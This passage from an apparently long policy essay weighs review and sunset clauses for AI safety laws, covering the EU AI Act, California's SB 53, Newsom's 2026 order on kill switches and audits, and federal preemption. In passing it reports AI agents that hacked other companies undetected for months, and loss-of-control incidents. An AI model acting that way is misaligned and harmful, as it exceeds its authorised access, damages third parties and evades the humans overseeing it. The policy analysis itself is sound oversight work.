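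The assessment found no immediate need to change the list of high-risk uses. It also concluded that the prohibitions, in force for 15 months, had applied for too short a time to judge how they were working. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that were supposed to enforce them, so there was probably little enforcement to study. A yearly review can easily find several times in a row that it is too early to judge.

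The assessment did identify a possible gap in the law for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A new prohibition on such systems has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards (Council of the EU, 2026).

The timing suggests that the review did not cause this change. The prohibition was part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on it in May 2026, after months of negotiation, and the assessment appeared on May 22. The review may have confirmed a decision that negotiators were already making.

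The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the AI Act without waiting for a scheduled review. It became law about nine months after the Commission proposed it, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). But its most important change postponed the rules for high-risk AI before they began to apply. Delays in technical standards and guidance influenced that decision, so it was based on evidence about people's readiness to comply rather than the rules' effects.

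The postponement also weakens the later reviews. Rules for uses such as hiring and education will now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, so the Commission will have eight months of experience with them, instead of two years, when it reports on August 2, 2028. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will start on the day that report is due. The review of frontier developers' duties is less affected, since the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026 and will have three years of experience by the full review in 2029. Legislators could avoid this problem by counting the review period from the day a duty starts to apply.

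### What moved California in 2026

California's reconsideration of SB 53 began with an order from the governor. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, cites apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16, or 59 days, to advise on at least four possible changes:

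- requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations in their labs for regular audits
- having such organizations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- broadening the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

Newsom's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

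The agency consulted four outside experts and Cal OES, and the Governor of California announced the results on November 18. The report recommended that the state set baseline standards and give officials the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes several recommendations that would help evaluators. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

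These are still proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. In the same week as the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attacks by its agents. The lawsuit may produce evidence that is unavailable under SB 53, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents.

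SB 53's scheduled review could not have produced the November recommendations, because none of the four changes in the governor's order concerns the three definitions that the Department of Technology has to consider. The order was also much faster than a yearly review cycle. Under New York's schedule, California's first report would have been due about 18 months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

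A broader scheduled review could still have been useful, because the order covered whether possible amendments would be feasible and effective, but not whether the existing duties had worked. Before requiring outsiders to verify every framework, for example, legislators might want to know how many commitments companies had broken and how many internal-use summaries had arrived late. If companies had kept nearly all of their commitments and still had serious incidents, the commitments were probably too weak, and verifying them would help less than setting better standards.

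Reviews that happen only after bad news also make new rules look more effective than they are. Suppose that an industry averages four serious incidents a year, and legislators amend the law only after a year with seven or more. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, those years would average 7.8 incidents and the years after them would average four. Incidents would fall by nearly half on average, even if the amendment had no effect. A review on a fixed date avoids this bias because the date doesn't depend on how bad the year was.

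A law could schedule a review for a fixed date and also require an early review within, say, 60 days of a serious incident. Both reviews should cover the same core questions so that their results are comparable.

### The new laws on verifiers and auditors

In September 2026, Newsom also signed two laws that could give later reviews better evidence. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence. Newsom's order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and sets a December 1, 2027, deadline for the work on auditors.

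The laws set up a profession before creating a general duty to hire its members. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of the July version of the bill, that California had enacted no independent auditing requirement. Under that version, failing to meet one of the new standards would also not by itself make a company liable. Unless the Legislature adopts the November recommendations, frontier developers can therefore choose whether to be verified, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

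The July version had its own review clause, under which a new seven-member commission would reconsider its standards at least once a year and revise them to reflect changes in the law, technology, industry standards and best practices. That list did not include whether the standards had prevented any harm. However, the commission could also run voluntary pilot programs to evaluate the standards' effectiveness. This is the closest that any of these California measures comes to testing a rule before everyone has to follow it. If more companies volunteered than a pilot could take, the state could choose among them at random, which would create a fair comparison group without reducing safety.

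Auditors' independence will affect how useful their findings are. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. The November report suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. It also suggested that the state license verification organizations and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. Assigning auditors would also help reviewers compare audit results over several years, because if companies choose their own auditors, results could improve only because the companies found more lenient ones.

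### Review and sunset clauses in other fields

Britain has made scheduled review routine. Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, ministers who issue regulations affecting business must generally either include a review clause or explain why one would be inappropriate. The first review report is due within five years. It must state what the regulation was meant to achieve, assess how far it has done so, and consider whether a less burdensome rule could achieve the same aims. These are much better questions for an evaluator than SB 53's, and a California clause could copy them almost word for word. The weakness of the British clauses is that the regulation normally stays in force whatever the review finds and however late it arrives.

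A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators than a scheduled review does, because the law expires on a set date unless they renew it. But renewal can become a formality. After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

The American ban on assault weapons is a closer parallel to an AI safety law, because its supporters hoped it would reduce mass shootings, which are rare. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year sunset and required the Attorney General to study its effects. In a study published shortly before Congress let the ban expire in 2004, researchers led by the criminologist Christopher Koper could not clearly credit it with any of the recent fall in gun violence. They also warned that it was too early for a firm conclusion,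 partly because the law let people keep the weapons and large magazines they already owned.

The default outcome mattered a great deal because the evidence was inconclusive. If the law had continued unless Congress repealed it, the ban might well have stayed in place after the same study. Evidence about catastrophes under an AI safety law will almost certainly be inconclusive too, so legislators who choose the default may in effect be choosing the result of the review.

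### The dispute over evidence

People who study AI policy disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues favors tying policy closely to evidence, but it counts historical analysis, modeling and simulations as evidence, as well as observed harm. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds, as a source of evidence for later laws.

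In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more research partly to delay regulation, and AI companies could do the same. Companies also control most of the evidence about their own models. The paper concludes that governments should begin with rules that help people find and study risks, and it lists 15 goals for such rules.

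The two sides therefore agree on a lot. Both would support incident reporting, for example, because it produces evidence and doesn't require proof of a catastrophe first. They disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is weak, especially about costly rules such as mandatory audits or limits on releasing a model.

Casper and co-authors are right that a legislature waiting for statistical proof would never act, because proof that a law had reduced the risk of catastrophe would take centuries to collect. The same standard would keep a useless law in place if opponents had to prove that it didn't work.

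But governments can make decisions without statistical proof. Suppose that a law covers seven developers and has a 50% chance of halving a 1% yearly risk of a $1 billion catastrophe for each of them. The expected benefit is

7 × 0.5% × $1 billion × 50% = $17.5 million a year

The law is then worth having if it costs less than that. Five years without a catastrophe would hardly change the answer, raising the 50% only to about 54% and the expected benefit to $18.9 million.

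Supporters of evidence-based policy can fairly object that the 50% is a guess. If the law had only a 1% chance of working, the expected benefit would be $350,000, and almost any serious program of audits would cost more. Somebody could justify nearly any rule with invented probabilities. Better evidence about safeguards and company practice can replace some of this guesswork, though it can't measure the risk of catastrophe directly.

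Evidence can also change what companies ask for. In 2024, Anthropic argued that it wasn't yet obvious which testing rules would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was to try a system and "generate evidence about it". By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for binding rules that could block the release of a dangerous model, because he thought the risks were now "clearly here". The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes both statements. The change could be seen as evidence-based policy working as it should, though a critic could say that two years of warnings should not have been necessary.

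### Questions and defaults fixed in advance

A review clause can partly address concerns about both entrenching bad rules and delaying action if it sets the questions in advance and specifies what happens by default when the answers are unclear. Supporters of a law then can't choose a flattering measurement afterward, and weak evidence no longer leads automatically to inaction.

A law could, for example, require its reviewers to report whether the median time to detect an agent's unauthorized action fell by at least half between 2027 and 2030, and how many published commitments companies had broken. It should also include an open question about dangers its drafters did not anticipate. A list of dangers written in early 2025 might well have left out agents that break into other companies' servers.

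Different parts of the law need different defaults:

| Part of the law | If the review is late or inconclusive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to publish a plan, report incidents and keep records | They continue | They are fairly cheap, and the next review needs the data |
| A particular safety test or technical threshold | It expires after three years unless an agency renews it | Tests and thresholds quickly become obsolete |
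| A stricter duty, such as outside audits | It begins unless companies have met a standard set in advance | Companies then have a reason to produce the evidence |

A sunset clause for the whole law would be a poor choice. It would end incident reporting for lack of evidence, even though such reporting is one of the few ways to get that evidence. It would also reward companies for sharing as little as possible before the review. The default for audits reverses this incentive, since a company that withheld its data could not show that it had met the standard.

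These defaults have drawbacks. Companies might game the measured targets, so the reviewer should be able to reject a result that shows signs of gaming. An automatic rule may also take effect at a bad time, such as before there are enough qualified auditors. Legislators can always repeal the clause, but only by a public vote.

A review clause should also require the government to respond to the review. A good model is Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, under which an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress toward its emissions targets, and the government must respond by October 15. A state AI law could similarly require an independent body to publish its review by July 1 and the governor to answer each recommendation by October 1, giving reasons for any rejections.

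### Federal preemption

A federal law could end a state's law before its first full review. SB 53 says that it doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, meaning that federal law overrides it. (SB 53 itself preempts recent rules by California's cities and counties on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws more than once. Dunne recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a large budget bill that would have blocked them. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Dunne reports that Colorado, Utah and Texas rolled back or narrowed legislation as a result. A state law can therefore change before its review even if Congress does nothing.

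The most relevant proposal is the "Great American AI Act", a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would require companies to report on risk mitigation and safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also license independent organizations to audit the development of large models. The proposal was still a discussion draft in July, and in mid-November Newsom was still criticizing the lack of any meaningful federal oversight. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to start again in the next one.

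If a similar law replaced the three state laws on July 1, 2027, SB 53 would have been in force for 18 months and might have produced one yearly incident summary. New York's law would have ended after six months, before its first yearly report. Illinois would never have had an audit. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide real-world evidence for federal policy, but Congress would have acted before most of that evidence existed.

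Federal preemption would have some benefits for evaluation. A single federal system could produce one national count of incidents, and companies would not have to report the same event to several agencies under different deadlines. Little would be lost by way of comparison, because the three state laws offer few useful comparisons anyway. The main loss would be continuity, if the federal definition of an incident differed from the states'.

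Congress could protect most of that continuity with a few transition rules. Companies would keep the records that state laws had required, and states would transfer their incident reports to the federal agency under the same confidentiality rules. For one year, the agency would also classify incidents under the old state definition. Each state would complete a final review of its law, even if the law no longer applied.

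Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", which would let states add stricter rules. A floor would leave states some room to experiment, for example by trying random audits before Congress requires them everywhere. If federal law instead barred stricter state rules, Congress would have to run those experiments itself, and the law would need its own review clause.
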